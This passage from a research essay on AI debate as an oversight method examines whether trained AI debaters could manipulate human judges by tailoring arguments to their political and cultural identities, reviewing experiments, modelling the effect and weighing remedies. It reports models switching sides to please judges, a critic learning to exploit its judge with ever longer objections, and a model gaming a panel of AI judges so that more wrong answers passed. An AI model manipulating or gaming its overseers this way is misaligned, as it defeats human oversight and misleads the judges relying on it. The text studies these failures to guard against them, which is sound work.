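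The 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, in which debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, involved mistaken beliefs that have no connection to identity. For example, some judges who believed that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s had promoted exploratory research into such aircraft or restricted an existing market. Their mistaken belief made the wrong answer more attractive. About half of the judges began with a wrong general belief, and each judged only one debate.

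The experiments involved 507 people across several formats, but the percentages imply that the main result comes from only about 92 of them. These judges also started below 50% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing. If some of them were guessing, guessing again would have moved their accuracy closer to 50% even if they had learned nothing from the debate. The consultancy group started at 51.25%, so guessing again would not have been expected to raise its accuracy. This effect can't explain why the debate judges finished as high as 57.6%, but it may explain part of their improvement.

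Carro and colleagues reanalysed the individual verdicts as if groups of judges had voted, and found that groups did better than individuals. Debate raised the accuracy of majority votes from 43.1% to 62.5%, and of votes weighted by confidence from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weighting makes sense because confident judges were more often right. After the debate, judges who put their confidence at 85 or more were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% of all judges. Identity framing could disrupt this relationship if it made judges confident in wrong answers, but nobody has tested that. Whether a panel would protect against identity framing also depends on who sits on it.

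This is encouraging evidence that debate can correct false beliefs that people have no social reason to keep, such as the belief that Concorde never existed. Before a debate, a judge who has mixed up some facts may give the same wrong answer as a judge who would be embarrassed to agree with the other side, but the same arguments may not persuade both.

A judge may also have prior beliefs about the AI itself. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues asked 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model's own answer was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. This deference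 to a machine with a good record is unrelated to the judge's social group, but it could add to the effect of an identity frame if the judge knew which answer the AI favoured.

### What debaters did when they knew the judge

In these experiments, debaters who faced human judges had no information about them. Rahman and colleagues' instructions to debaters described the claim, the sources and the rules, but not the judge. Two language models classified the persuasion strategies in the transcripts. The most common was presenting conflicting evidence, which appeared in about two-thirds of debates, while attempts to build rapport, encourage empathy or address psychological needs were rare. The strategies also included "common ground", or building on beliefs or values that the speaker and listener share, but Rahman and colleagues report no figure for it. The rarity of emotional appeals is only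 mildly reassuring, because the debaters knew nothing about their judges and had been told that judges would reward verifiable evidence and penalise unsupported claims.

In a second experiment in the same paper, copies of GPT-4o acted as judges, each playing one of the people from the human study. In one version, both debaters received a profile of the judge with the information they would need for identity framing, including details such as age, politics, income, ethnicity and religion, along with answers to 13 questions about COVID-19. They were told to use the profile to their advantage and reminded that the main objective was to win, "not absolute honesty". The judges were right 78.5% of the time in this version, and 77.3% when the debaters had no profile.

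This is the closest any of these studies came to testing identity framing in a debate. Accuracy did not visibly fall, but accuracy is the wrong measure of whether tailoring persuades. Both debaters had the same profile, so if tailoring won votes, it may have won about as many for the false answer as for the true one. To detect an effect, an experimenter would need debates in which only one side tailored its case, and would have to count that side's wins whether or not it was right.

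In the sample transcripts, the debaters seem to have hardly used the judge's profile. In one, the judge was a sceptic, and the question was whether the virus is genetically dissimilar to coronaviruses found in pangolins. The debater defending dissimilarity could have appealed to the judge's suspicion that the virus was man-made. Instead it cited a 90.32% genetic match, which it called too low to count as closely related, and said that the virus had split from bat viruses 40 to 70 years ago, an awkward point to make to someone who thinks a laboratory created it. The debater won anyway, though its answer was wrong. The other debate, with a mainstream judge, was about the sizes of Facebook groups for and against vaccines. The debaters argued about whether a group's influence is related to its size, and neither praised people who get vaccinated or mentioned the judge's politics.

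Two transcripts cannot establish what happened in hundreds of debates, and a debater could tailor its choice of evidence to the judge without leaving an obvious trace. The transcripts do show that a debater instructed to exploit a judge's profile does not always appeal to the judge's identity. They are much weaker evidence about a system trained on the verdicts of thousands of debates, because GPT-4o was not trained to win these debates and is an old model by the standards of late 2026.

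### Choosing the judge's side

Debaters can adapt quickly when they are free to choose what to defend. In an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) used questions without an agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should continue with a project that the military would probably use for mass destruction. They put 300 such questions to four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), repeating and rewording each one. They kept the 145 that every model answered consistently and treated each model's answer as its own view.

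Each model then had to choose a side to defend before a judge whose described character conflicted with its view. In one case, a model that put duty above retribution faced a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. All four models abandoned their own view much more often with a description of the judge than without one (p < 0.0001). The two OpenAI models switched sides more often in debate, and the other two more often in consultancy, where no opponent would argue back.

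The models tailored their positions to a fictional judge. The actual judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. The experiment therefore shows that models will tailor their position to a judge, but it does not show whether doing so helps them win. It also concerns which position a debater argues for, rather than how it presents the evidence. Most AI debate designs assign the sides, so debaters can tailor only their presentation.

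Models in the 2025 study also won more often when they defended their own view than when they argued against it. The judge's opinions may explain this result, so it may not mean that pleasing the judge has a cost. In debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, the judge chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time, regardless of which models were arguing and which side each was on. If the judge tended to share the debaters' views, as similarly trained models might, then debaters who defended their own view would often have been defending the judge's view too. In a separate comparison of individual arguments, another model rated those that debaters made against their own views as clearer and more relevant, which also supports this explanation. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial part in the verdicts.

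### AI models as stand-ins for opinionated judges

Testing identity framing on AI models playing hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians would be much cheaper than testing it on real people, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the same debates that people had judged and compared the verdicts. AI judges playing a specific person agreed with that person 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for judges without a persona and 50% expected by chance. In these debates, giving the model a person's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19 did not help it match that person's verdicts.

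In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues also planted beliefs in AI judges by stating either the correct or the incorrect general belief in their instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, debate raised accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges given the correct belief and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% among those given the incorrect one. Debate thus moved the two groups further apart, much as balanced arguments about the HPV vaccine and nanotechnology had polarised people. But these judges may simply have been following their instructions, whereas a person who resists an argument is defending a belief formed over years. The effect also varied between models, with debate raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when it was given the incorrect belief.

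Even without planted beliefs, AI judges did not benefit reliably from debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a decline that just missed statistical significance. Both started with high accuracy, so they had less to gain than the human judges. An experimenter might still use AI judges to screen out badly written debates, but findings about identity would have to come from human judges, who have identities.

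### Rhetoric added to one side

Unlike the COVID-19 study, the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues had a one-sided design. For each of four stories, they generated an ordinary debate, then rewrote one side's later speeches to add a rhetorical device such as jargon or extra length. Because that side was sometimes wrong, they could measure the device's effect on verdicts separately from the effect of being right.

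On average, verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the device (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant by itself. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that devices of this kind can move verdicts, but not that any particular one does.

After giving their verdict, only 30% of judges correctly identified the side with the device, and 11% named the type of device. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the device may have protected them from it, or, since the question came after the verdict, judges who had just rejected a side may have been quicker to call it biased. Identity framing could be even harder to notice than jargon or length, because a remark that fits the judge's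 outlook may seem like common sense.

The order in which debaters speak can matter more than a deliberate persuasion tactic. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second, so any test of identity framing would have to balance speaking order. Among judges who explained their verdict, those who cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Attention to evidence may make people better judges, or the physical evidence in these stories may just have pointed clearly at the culprit.

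The result is hard to apply to identity framing for two reasons. The opponent's speeches stayed the same when the device was added, so the opponent never had a chance to point it out, and nothing was adapted to the individual judge. Liu and colleagues considered studying confirmation bias but left it out because it is difficult to manipulate through text alone. To manipulate it, they would have had to know what each judge already believed about an invented crime. Identity is easier to study in this respect because a questionnaire can measure people's values in advance, and the geoengineering and Zika experiments show that a short text can change what a piece of evidence seems to imply about those values.

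### A direct test of identity framing

The missing experiment would combine Liu and colleagues' one-sided design with the worldview scales from the cultural cognition studies. Researchers would recruit equal numbers of hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians, and measure their values at least a week before the debate so that the questionnaire did not prime them to think about politics. Each person would judge only one debate, because someone who judged several might notice that one side kept mentioning property or equality. Judges would receive a bonus for a correct verdict.

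The questions would need known answers. Half should be obscure and unrelated to group identity, and a trial run with plain debates should confirm that the two groups of judges reach similar verdicts on them. The other half should already be politically charged, because the geoengineering experiment suggests that a congenial frame helps mainly when the evidence would otherwise seem threatening.

One debater would add a single sentence about values to its evidence, and its opponent would add a neutral sentence of the same length, since length alone may sway judges. In the groundwater example from earlier, the debater arguing that the water table has fallen could use these sentences:

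| Sentence after the well readings | Hierarchical individualist | Egalitarian communitarian |
|---|---|---|
| A shortage like that strengthens the case for letting farmers own their water and trade it. | Matches | Clashes |
| A shortage like that strengthens the case for sharing the water equally under public control. | Clashes | Matches |
| A shortage like that means that the valley's pumps have to lift the water further. | Neutral | Neutral |

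The debater arguing that the water table has not fallen would need its own value sentences. It might say that steady levels show how well farmers look after what they own, or how well a community looks after what it shares. None of the value sentences should cite endorsements, because those could also count as evidence. Both kinds of judge see each value sentence, so a better-written one would have the same advantage in the matching and clashing conditions.

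A statistical model of the verdicts could then separate the appeal of value-laden language in general from the appeal of language that suits the judge:

log(odds that the judge chooses side A) = α + βF + γFM

F is +1 if side A has the value sentence and −1 if side B has it. M is +1 if the sentence matches the judge's values and −1 if it clashes. α is the initial strength of side A's case, and would differ from question to question. β measures how much a value sentence helps the side that uses it, and γ measures how much more it helps when it matches. If identity framing works, γ should be greater than zero. But γ could be positive just because clashing sentences do harm, as the uncongenial Zika stories did. A debater gains from matching the judge's values only if β + γ is also greater than zero.

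The required number of judges depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose a matching sentence moves verdicts by 7 percentage points, which is roughly what the geoengineering result would imply. In an evenly balanced debate, side A would then win 57% of the time when it had the sentence and 43% when its opponent did. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judges in each of these two conditions is

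n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.57 × 0.43 + 0.43 × 0.57) / 0.14² ≈ 196

That means about 400 judges for matching sentences and another 400 for clashing ones. If the true shift were only 3 points, which is within the range of the messages' effects in the climate megastudy, the total would rise from about 800 to about 4,400. These are minimum figures because they ignore differences between questions. Comparing obscure questions with charged ones would require even more judges.

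The researchers should record more than the verdict. Before deciding, judges could rate how reliable the well readings are, which would show whether the frame changed their view of the evidence or just their sympathy for the speaker. After deciding, they could say whether either debater seemed to appeal to their values. The researchers should place the value sentence equally often on the correct and incorrect sides. A frame that moved verdicts by the same amount in both cases would barely change average accuracy in evenly balanced debates, even though it would be swaying judges regardless of which side was correct.

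The opponent's speeches should stay fixed in the first version, as they did in the detective debates, so that only the sentence varies. In a second version, the opponent could read the sentence and reply to it, which is closer to a real debate.

Even a clear positive result would not show whether debaters would discover the tactic without being told about it. To find out, researchers could train two sets of debaters on verdicts from human judges, give only one set a description of each judge's values, and never mention framing to either. If the informed debaters began to add sentences like those in the table, and those sentences won verdicts that the same evidence alone did not, then training alone would have produced identity framing. The critic in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues also learned through training alone to exploit its judge, by writing ever longer objections, but that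 judge was an AI, which can supply verdicts far faster and more cheaply than people can.

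## Whether an opposing debater or the rules of debate can cancel an identity frame

In debate, unlike consultancy, each advocate has an opponent that loses if the advocate wins. If one debater frames its evidence to affirm the judge's identity, the other can do the same, and the two frames might cancel, leaving the judge to decide on the evidence. A simple model can only illustrate when this would happen, because nobody has measured its terms in an AI debate.

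### When frames cancel

Suppose a question has one true answer and one false one. A judge's odds are the probability of the true answer divided by the probability of the false one. Taking the logarithm of the odds lets separate influences add up instead of multiplying. For a judge j, let the final log-odds be

L = E + T(j) − F(j)

Judge j's log-odds for the true answer are L = E + T(j) − F(j), where E is the log-odds from the evidence alone, and T(j) and F(j) are the boosts that the true and false answers get from their frames. Each boost depends on the judge's identity and is negative if the frame backfires. The judge picks the true answer when L is above zero, so when the evidence favours the truth, framing flips the verdict only if F(j) − T(j) is greater than E. If the two frames are equally strong with this judge, they cancel and L equals E.

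The rules of debate don't make the two sides' identity frames equally strong. A debater can draw out only the implications its answer has, and sometimes only one answer has an implication the judge will like. Suppose the judge is a hierarchical individualist and the debate is about how long a herbicide stays in the soil. If it breaks down within weeks, farmers need no new rules, which this judge will be glad to hear. If it lasts for years, the obvious implication is regulation. The debater defending the second answer could look for a more welcome implication, such as a market for a cleaner product, much as the geoengineering story supplied one for climate change. But it may find only a weak frame or none, and the answer with the stronger frame may be false.

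Suppose the evidence favours the true answer by 3 to 1, and only the debater arguing for the false answer uses an identity frame. The frame multiplies the judge's odds on the false answer by 4 if it suits the judge's identity, and divides them by 4 if the judge has an opposed identity.

| Judge | Odds from the evidence | Effect of the frame | Final odds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame suits the judge | 3 to 1 | Divides by 4 | 3 to 4 | False answer |
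| Frame offends the judge | 3 to 1 | Multiplies by 4 | 12 to 1 | True answer |

These two judges would tie in a majority vote. Averaging their log-odds gives ½(ln ¾ + ln 12) = ln 3, which restores the 3 to 1 odds from the evidence. Averaging their probabilities, 43% and 92%, gives 68%, or odds of about 2 to 1.

Averaging log-odds cancels the frame exactly only if the frame helps with one judge as much as it hurts with the other. The shifts in the geoengineering experiment were roughly symmetric, but those in the Zika experiment were not. If the frame swayed the first judge but had no effect on the second, the average would be 1.5 to 1. The panel also needs equal numbers of each kind of judge. With two of the first kind for each one of the second, the average is about 1.9 to 1. Both kinds of judge must give the evidence the same weight and report their confidence accurately, and the frame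 must have the same effect whether the evidence is strong or weak. Finally, all the judges must read the same debate. A debater that could write to each judge separately would give each one a frame that appealed to them, so both judges would end at 3 to 4, and the average would be 3 to 4 as well.

The factor of 4 was chosen for easy arithmetic and is probably far too large. Liu and colleagues analysed their detective debates with a similar model, in which a rhetorical device adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the side that uses it. In an otherwise evenly balanced debate, their average shift of 8.6 percentage points multiplies the odds by about 1.4. A frame that strong would flip a verdict only when the evidence left the judge less than about 58% sure of the true answer. This still matters because AI debate is meant for questions that judges find hard.

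### How rewards for winning could teach framing

During training, a debater tries many versions of an argument and becomes more likely to use the ones that won. If arguments that mention property rights win slightly more often than others, the debater will mention property rights more often. This can happen even if the debater does not intend to manipulate anyone and has no concept of a hierarchical individualist. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) described the general danger as a debater finding a "bug" in the human judge.

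How much training rewards a frame depends on how well the debater can guess which judges will like it. Suppose a frame raises the chance of winning by δ with a judge it suits and lowers it by δ with a judge it offends. If the debater guesses correctly with probability a, its average gain is

aδ − (1 − a)δ = (2a − 1)δ

With δ at 7 percentage points, a debater that guesses the judge's values at random gains nothing, one that is right 70% of the time gains 2.8 points, and one that is always right gains the full 7. The debater needs only a clue that correlates with the judge's values, such as a profile, a question the judge asked in an earlier round or the judge's wording, and can do without the judge's name or voting record.

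The same formula applies when the debater knows nothing about individual judges but most judges in the pool share an identity. If 70% of the people hired as judges are egalitarian communitarians, a frame that suits them gains 2.8 points on average. Training would then teach the debater to use that frame with every judge.

Kenton and colleagues showed how training on verdicts can go wrong without an opponent. One AI wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a weaker AI judged whether to accept them. As training went on, the judge accepted more of the solutions while fewer of them were correct. The researchers averaged eight verdicts from the same judge for each solution, which reduces random noise but doesn't correct any consistent weakness in the judge.

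Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this decline. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. So an opponent can limit the exploitation of a judge, at least in mathematics, where it can point to a faulty step. But the critic also learned to win by writing at length, so an opponent can introduce exploits of its own. An identity frame may be harder to rebut than faulty algebra because it doesn't have to contain a mistake.

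### Systematic error in debate theory

The theory behind debate starts from a procedure that breaks a question into every possible sub-question and asks people the simplest ones. That would take far too much work, so debate is supposed to reach the same answer by following only one path of sub-questions. If people are wrong about the simplest questions, even a perfect debate will reproduce their errors.

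Recent theory mostly still assumes that human judgement is correct. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that a single run of its protocol catches a false answer with probability ρ^(−d), where d is the number of levels of sub-questions and ρ measures how sensitive each answer is to errors in the answers below it. Enough repetitions make detection almost certain. But at the bottom level, a debater wins if its answer matches human judgement, which the proof treats as correct. If an identity frame had changed that judgement, repeated runs would confirm the resulting error.

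In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tries to relax the assumption by supposing that people are wrong about at most a small fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, argues that it is false. Bob may choose any set of questions, up to ε of the total, and change people's answers to them however it likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any such set of errors. In the groundwater example, a case that depends on one endorsement from the ranchers would fail if Bob could overturn the judge's opinion of that endorsement, while a case built on forty separate well readings might survive the loss of a few.

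It is hard to decide which questions ε is a fraction of. Suppose people are wrong about 1 in 100 of the questions they ordinarily meet, and all of those errors concern politically loaded questions. If trained debaters steered half of their debates to the questions people get wrong, people would be wrong in half of the debates. Irving points out this danger in general terms. Identity framing would be an easy way to bring it about, because a sentence about farmers' rights can turn a routine question about a well into a loaded one. Researchers could instead measure errors on the questions that trained debaters put to judges. Those questions can be observed, but researchers would still have to find out how well people answer them.

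In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that researchers could compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams that had more time. Or they could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly, which he admitted "isn't amazing". The first method is weaker where identity is involved. If Kahan is right that skilled reasoners are often more polarised, experts who share an outlook could confirm one another's mistake, so the team would need members with opposed values.

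The safety case by Buhl and colleagues uses an AI imitation of human judges to decide debates, so the developer would have to show both that people's systematic errors are limited and that the imitation is faithful to people. A faithful imitation could still copy people's identity-protective habits, and debaters could then practise on it far more often than on real people. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring human error in trial debates whose answers are known, but warn that results from fields like mathematics may not carry over to questions whose answers nobody can check. They also leave open how small the error must be. In a footnote, they add that a debate over whether a research paper contains untrue claims might not expose statements that are true but subtly misleading or poorly framed, as identity-framed statements often are.

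Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Voudouris and colleagues also warn that a jury whose members share a bias will preserve it. They think the most important measure is how judges perform on the worst claims a debater could steer them to, not on average claims. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their own results concern only the average case, because they assigned their debaters fixed statements to defend.

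### Hiding who the judge is

The simplest remedy is to tell debaters nothing about the judge. In earlier experiments, OpenAI's o3 was far better at tailoring its case to a listener's values when it was given a description of them than when it had to ask. Models also often changed sides to suit a judge they had read about. In the formula above, hiding the judge's identity moves a towards 0.5, where framing gives no advantage.

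Hiding the judge's identity works only if the pool of judges is balanced and debaters can't infer the missing information. Debaters can learn something about judges from their questions and from the language and country of the debate. A designer could pass on the judge's questions in standard wording, or not allow questions, but then a confused judge might stay confused. Hiding the judge's identity also prevents debaters from adapting their explanations to what the judge already understands. The designer could disclose the judge's expertise and withhold age, religion and politics, though a judge's profession can hint at their values.

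This remedy also doesn't counter a frame that the debater uses without aiming it at anyone in particular. The news stories in the cultural cognition experiments affected readers whom the writers knew nothing about.

### Letting the opponent name the frame

An opponent could tell the judge that a remark about property rights has no bearing on whether the water table fell. In the worked example, this objection would restore the correct verdict if it removed slightly more than a fifth of the frame's effect, because the frame is worth ln 4 (1.39) against evidence worth ln 3 (1.10).

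No experiment has measured how much of the frame's effect such an objection removes. In the detective debates, judges who spotted which side used a rhetorical device chose that side less often, but no opponent had pointed it out to them. Evidence on whether further replies help is mixed. Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge was easier to exploit, and that an extra round of debate could make up for this. But in the code and logic experiments in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing later rebuttals made almost no difference. The paper recommends checking whether the judge verifies a critique or takes the critic's word for it.

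That distinction matters for identity framing because a judge can verify that the sentence about property doesn't mention the wells, but can't easily tell whether it has affected their own judgement. An opponent will therefore probably do better by making a narrow objection ("this remark would be equally true if the readings were wrong") than by accusing the debater of pandering.

Accusing a debater of identity framing also has drawbacks. The accusation takes up words that the opponent could have used to present evidence, and it may alert the judge to a political side of the question. A dishonest debater could also dismiss a relevant endorsement as a mere appeal to identity. If judges punished every accused debater, training would reward accusations whether or not they were true.

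### Neutral wording and scoring rubrics

A separate AI could also restate each argument in neutral words before the judge sees it. This should work best against moral vocabulary and prior affirmation. In the groundwater example, the restater would drop the lines about responsible owners and hard work and keep the readings. A congenial implication is harder to deal with. The restater would have to delete it, because the judge would still learn what the finding would mean from a flat restatement such as "the shortage supports tradable water rights."

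Deleting sentences requires someone to decide what counts as evidence. The ranchers' acceptance of the readings appeals to some judges, but it is also informative because it goes against the ranchers' interests. A strict restater would delete it. A lighter version would let either debater ask for the removal of any sentence that doesn't bear on the answer. This is similar to Buhl and colleagues' suggestion that debaters might block kinds of claims on which people tend to be wrong. Either version adds another system that could make mistakes, and debaters would learn to get frames past it, for instance by choosing which true facts to present. Even the word limits that Kenton and colleagues imposed, a much simpler restriction, also kept the critic from explaining some objections clearly.

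Neutral wording can't remove a meaning the subject already has. In the Zika experiment, the two value groups disagreed even after reading the plain story.

A scoring rubric acts on the judge instead of the text. Liu and colleagues note that researchers have proposed checklists, explicit decision criteria and training to help professional judges weigh evidence carefully. But a rubric that asks for an overall impression of the evidence could easily fail. Participants in the geoengineering experiment gave ratings of this kind, and the news stories changed those ratings. Narrower questions should be safer, such as how many wells there were, whether the readings cover both 2005 and 2025, and whether the opponent found an error in any of them.

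An identity frame may also have less effect if the judge assesses the evidence before reading the debate. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), AI judges often accepted plausible wrong answers when they scored a given solution. When a judge first had to commit to its own answer, it accepted only 1.2% of the wrong ones in a check of 128 cases. A human judge can't usually answer a debate question alone, but could rate the well readings before reading what the debaters say about them. The frame then couldn't affect the first rating, although the judge might still revise that rating later.

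Rubrics make judging slower, and a fixed rubric may leave out the consideration that decides an unusual case. A rubric also gives debaters something new to optimize for, because training would reward whatever earned points on it.

### Mixed panels

The model most directly supports a panel of judges with opposed values as the remedy, but adding more judges of the same kind can make a wrong verdict more likely. If the frame suits every judge, and each independently has a 43% chance of voting for the true answer, a majority of nine judges is right only 33% of the time.

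*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for what a panel gains. If each of K judges is wrong with probability ε and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the panel's error is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

If the judges' errors are independent, ρ is zero and the variance shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. If ρ is 0.5, seven judges still have 57% of the variance of one, and adding more judges can't bring it below 50%. In the paper's tests, the best panel of three AI judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the strongest judges made most of the same mistakes. Recruiting people with opposed values is a way to lower ρ on questions where identity matters.

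Combining judges' confidence keeps information that a simple vote discards, and confidence-weighted votes did best in the experiment on human judges by Carro and colleagues. But averaging log-odds gives extreme judges great influence. One judge at 1,000 to 1 outweighs nine who lean the other way at 2 to 1. A designer could cap the confidence that any judge may report, though this would also reduce the influence of some judges who have good reason to be sure.

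Discussion among the judges may not help. When Carro and colleagues made panels of identical AI models reach a consensus, judges in the minority gave in far more often than judges in the majority, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Discussion did improve the accuracy of seven-judge panels made up of different models with different personas, but it made almost no difference among people. A mixed panel would probably do better if its judges gave separate verdicts before any discussion, so that the larger group could not persuade the smaller one to switch.

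A mixed panel also changes what training rewards. Debaters have little reason to learn a frame that pleases one half of the panel and offends the other. They would still gain from a frame that both halves like, or from a phrase that each half takes as a sign of agreement with its own values. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* found something similar when it trained a model against three AI judges and used the lowest of their scores. The model learned to satisfy all three, and the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge not used in training also accepted more of them. Those judges did not have opposed human values, but the result suggests that training against a panel can shift a model's search to other weaknesses instead of ending it.

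A balanced panel is demanding in practice, since every debate needs several judges instead of one. The designer also has to measure the judges' values to balance the panel, which creates records that debaters must not see.

### Questions that do not ask which side the judge is on

The wording of the question can itself bring identity into a debate. Kahan, in *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, argues that people reason both to learn what scientists know and to express membership of a group. Some survey questions force them to choose between the two.

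One example is a true-or-false item from the US National Science Foundation: "human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals". Kahan compared answers to it with scores on an 18-question test of science comprehension. Among people with average scores, the relatively non-religious had about an 80% chance of answering "true", and the relatively religious about 30%. Higher scores didn't raise the religious group's chance. Religious people with exceptional scores had only about a 25% chance of answering "true", although they had about a 70% chance of solving a probability problem that almost nobody with an average score could solve.

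Adding "according to the theory of evolution" to the start of the item eliminated the difference between the two groups. Religious participants could then show what they knew about the theory without appearing to reject their faith. Kahan finds the same pattern in a question about whether human activity is warming the planet. At average levels of science comprehension, a liberal Democrat had an 80% chance of giving the scientific answer and a conservative Republican had a 20% chance. Among people one standard deviation above average, the figures were 90% and 15%. On a test written to separate knowledge of climate science from identity, Kahan reports little disagreement about what scientists have concluded.

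A debate could copy this approach by asking the judge about the evidence rather than the contested conclusion. For example, the judge could answer "Do the readings from these forty wells show a lower water table in 2025 than in 2005?" instead of "Are farmers using up the valley's groundwater?" The change is easy to make, requires no information about the judge and may work even on subjects that are already politically charged. It also suits debate, which is supposed to narrow a dispute to something a person can check.

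But rewording changes the question. Someone can correctly say what the theory of evolution claims without believing it, and could do so even if the theory were false. Kahan's participants also only had to recall a well-known scientific position, whereas debate is meant for questions that have no settled answer. Training a system to be right about what the forty readings show doesn't teach it whether the readings are accurate or whether farming caused the fall. Those questions need their own debates, in which a judge who suspects that officials want to restrict farmers may distrust the readings because of who took them.

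## Whether an honest debater may use identity-affirming framing

A judge who distrusts readings from wells because officials might use them to restrict farmers isn't judging the readings on their merits. A debater with the true answer could ignore that distrust and perhaps lose, or add a sentence that makes the readings easier to accept. Suppose for now that the debater is honest, meaning that it defends the answer it believes and says nothing it believes to be false. Whether it may add the sentence depends mainly on how the sentence affects the judge's reasoning.

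### The case for using it

Kahan's defence of identity-affirming framing starts from the fact that nobody can personally check more than a small part of science. People have to know whom to trust on each subject, and they learn this from others who share their outlook. Kahan and colleagues therefore regard cultural commitments as part of human rationality, not a defect in it. Relying on like-minded people usually works well, but it fails when agreeing with a factual claim comes to look like disloyalty to their group.

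On this view, a communicator who removes the hostile meaning restores the conditions for good judgement. Kahan and colleagues argue that no group should have to see accepting sound evidence as an attack on what it stands for, and that people of every outlook should hear about solutions that appeal to them. They therefore measure success by how far apart opposed groups remain when they consider the same evidence, rather than by how many people accept it. They expect such groups to converge on sound science if the effect could be strengthened and sustained, although their experiment did not follow participants over time.

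A second argument is that a debater can't avoid framing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of a surgeon describing an operation. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation with a 90% survival rate than one with a 10% fatality rate, though the two are the same. The surgeon has to give one of these figures, or at least give one first. Similarly, a bare report that forty wells show a falling water table may sound to a rancher like the start of a case for regulation. If the evidence will carry some meaning for the judge however it is presented, it seems odd to forbid the debater to choose a framing that lets the judge think clearly.

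The third argument comes from competition. Suppose the evidence alone leads judges to the true answer in 80% of debates. Suppose also that when only one side uses a frame, the frame decides 20 of every 100 debates in that side's favor, regardless of the evidence, and that when both sides use frames, each wins 10 of those 20. In either case, the evidence decides the other 80 debates with the same 80% accuracy, giving 64 true verdicts. The table shows the total number of true verdicts.

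| | Opponent abstains | Opponent uses frames |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater abstains | 80 | 64 |
| Honest debater uses frames | 84 | 74 |

The honest debater produces more true verdicts by using identity-affirming frames, whatever its opponent does. If it abstains on principle against an unscrupulous opponent, it keeps its own conduct clean, but ten more judges in every hundred end up believing something false.

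### The case against

The best reply is in the same table, where judges do better when neither side uses frames (80) than when both do (74). For someone who starts at even odds, a verdict raises the odds that the winning answer is true to 4 to 1 without frames, but only to about 2.8 to 1 with them. The numbers are invented, but the ordering holds whenever frames decide some debates at random and judging on the evidence does better than chance. If opposing frames cancelled exactly, the 74 would rise to 80, but nothing in debate guarantees that they do.

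Ideally only the honest debater could use identity-affirming framing, but the designer holds the debate to find out which side is honest. The rule therefore has to allow such framing for both sides or for neither. If the honest debater argues that it needs the framing to compete with an opponent who uses it, that is a reason to ban it for both.

Even if framing is unavoidable, that doesn't justify every use of it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man riding a packed subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, and he uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The deliberate shove isn't excused by the fact that some jostling was inevitable. Similarly, a debater can't avoid every association its words carry, but it can refrain from choosing them for their effect on a judge's loyalties.

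A congenial frame is also usually no evidence for the claim it accompanies. The remark that a shortage strengthens the case for tradable water rights would be just as true and welcome if somebody had forged the well readings. Kahan's measure of success doesn't capture this problem, because it measures how far groups differ, not whether either is right. In the geoengineering experiment, egalitarian communitarians lowered their ratings of an excerpt based on real research. If their earlier ratings were about right, the story made their judgement worse, yet the change counts as an improvement on Kahan's measure. That might be acceptable in public life for the sake of calmer discussion, but in a debate with a true answer, it doesn't help for two groups to agree on the false one.

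Congenial framing may also strengthen the habit it works around, because it invites the judge to consider what a claim means for farmers' rights when deciding whether it is true. A judge who accepted the shortage because it favoured water markets would have a motive to stop believing in it if the markets failed, even if the wells had not changed. And the next inconvenient finding may have no congenial implication. Kahan could reply that the habit already exists and that threats, not reassurance, trigger it. Nobody seems to have tested whether repeated reassurance strengthens or weakens it.

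### Removing a bias and adding one

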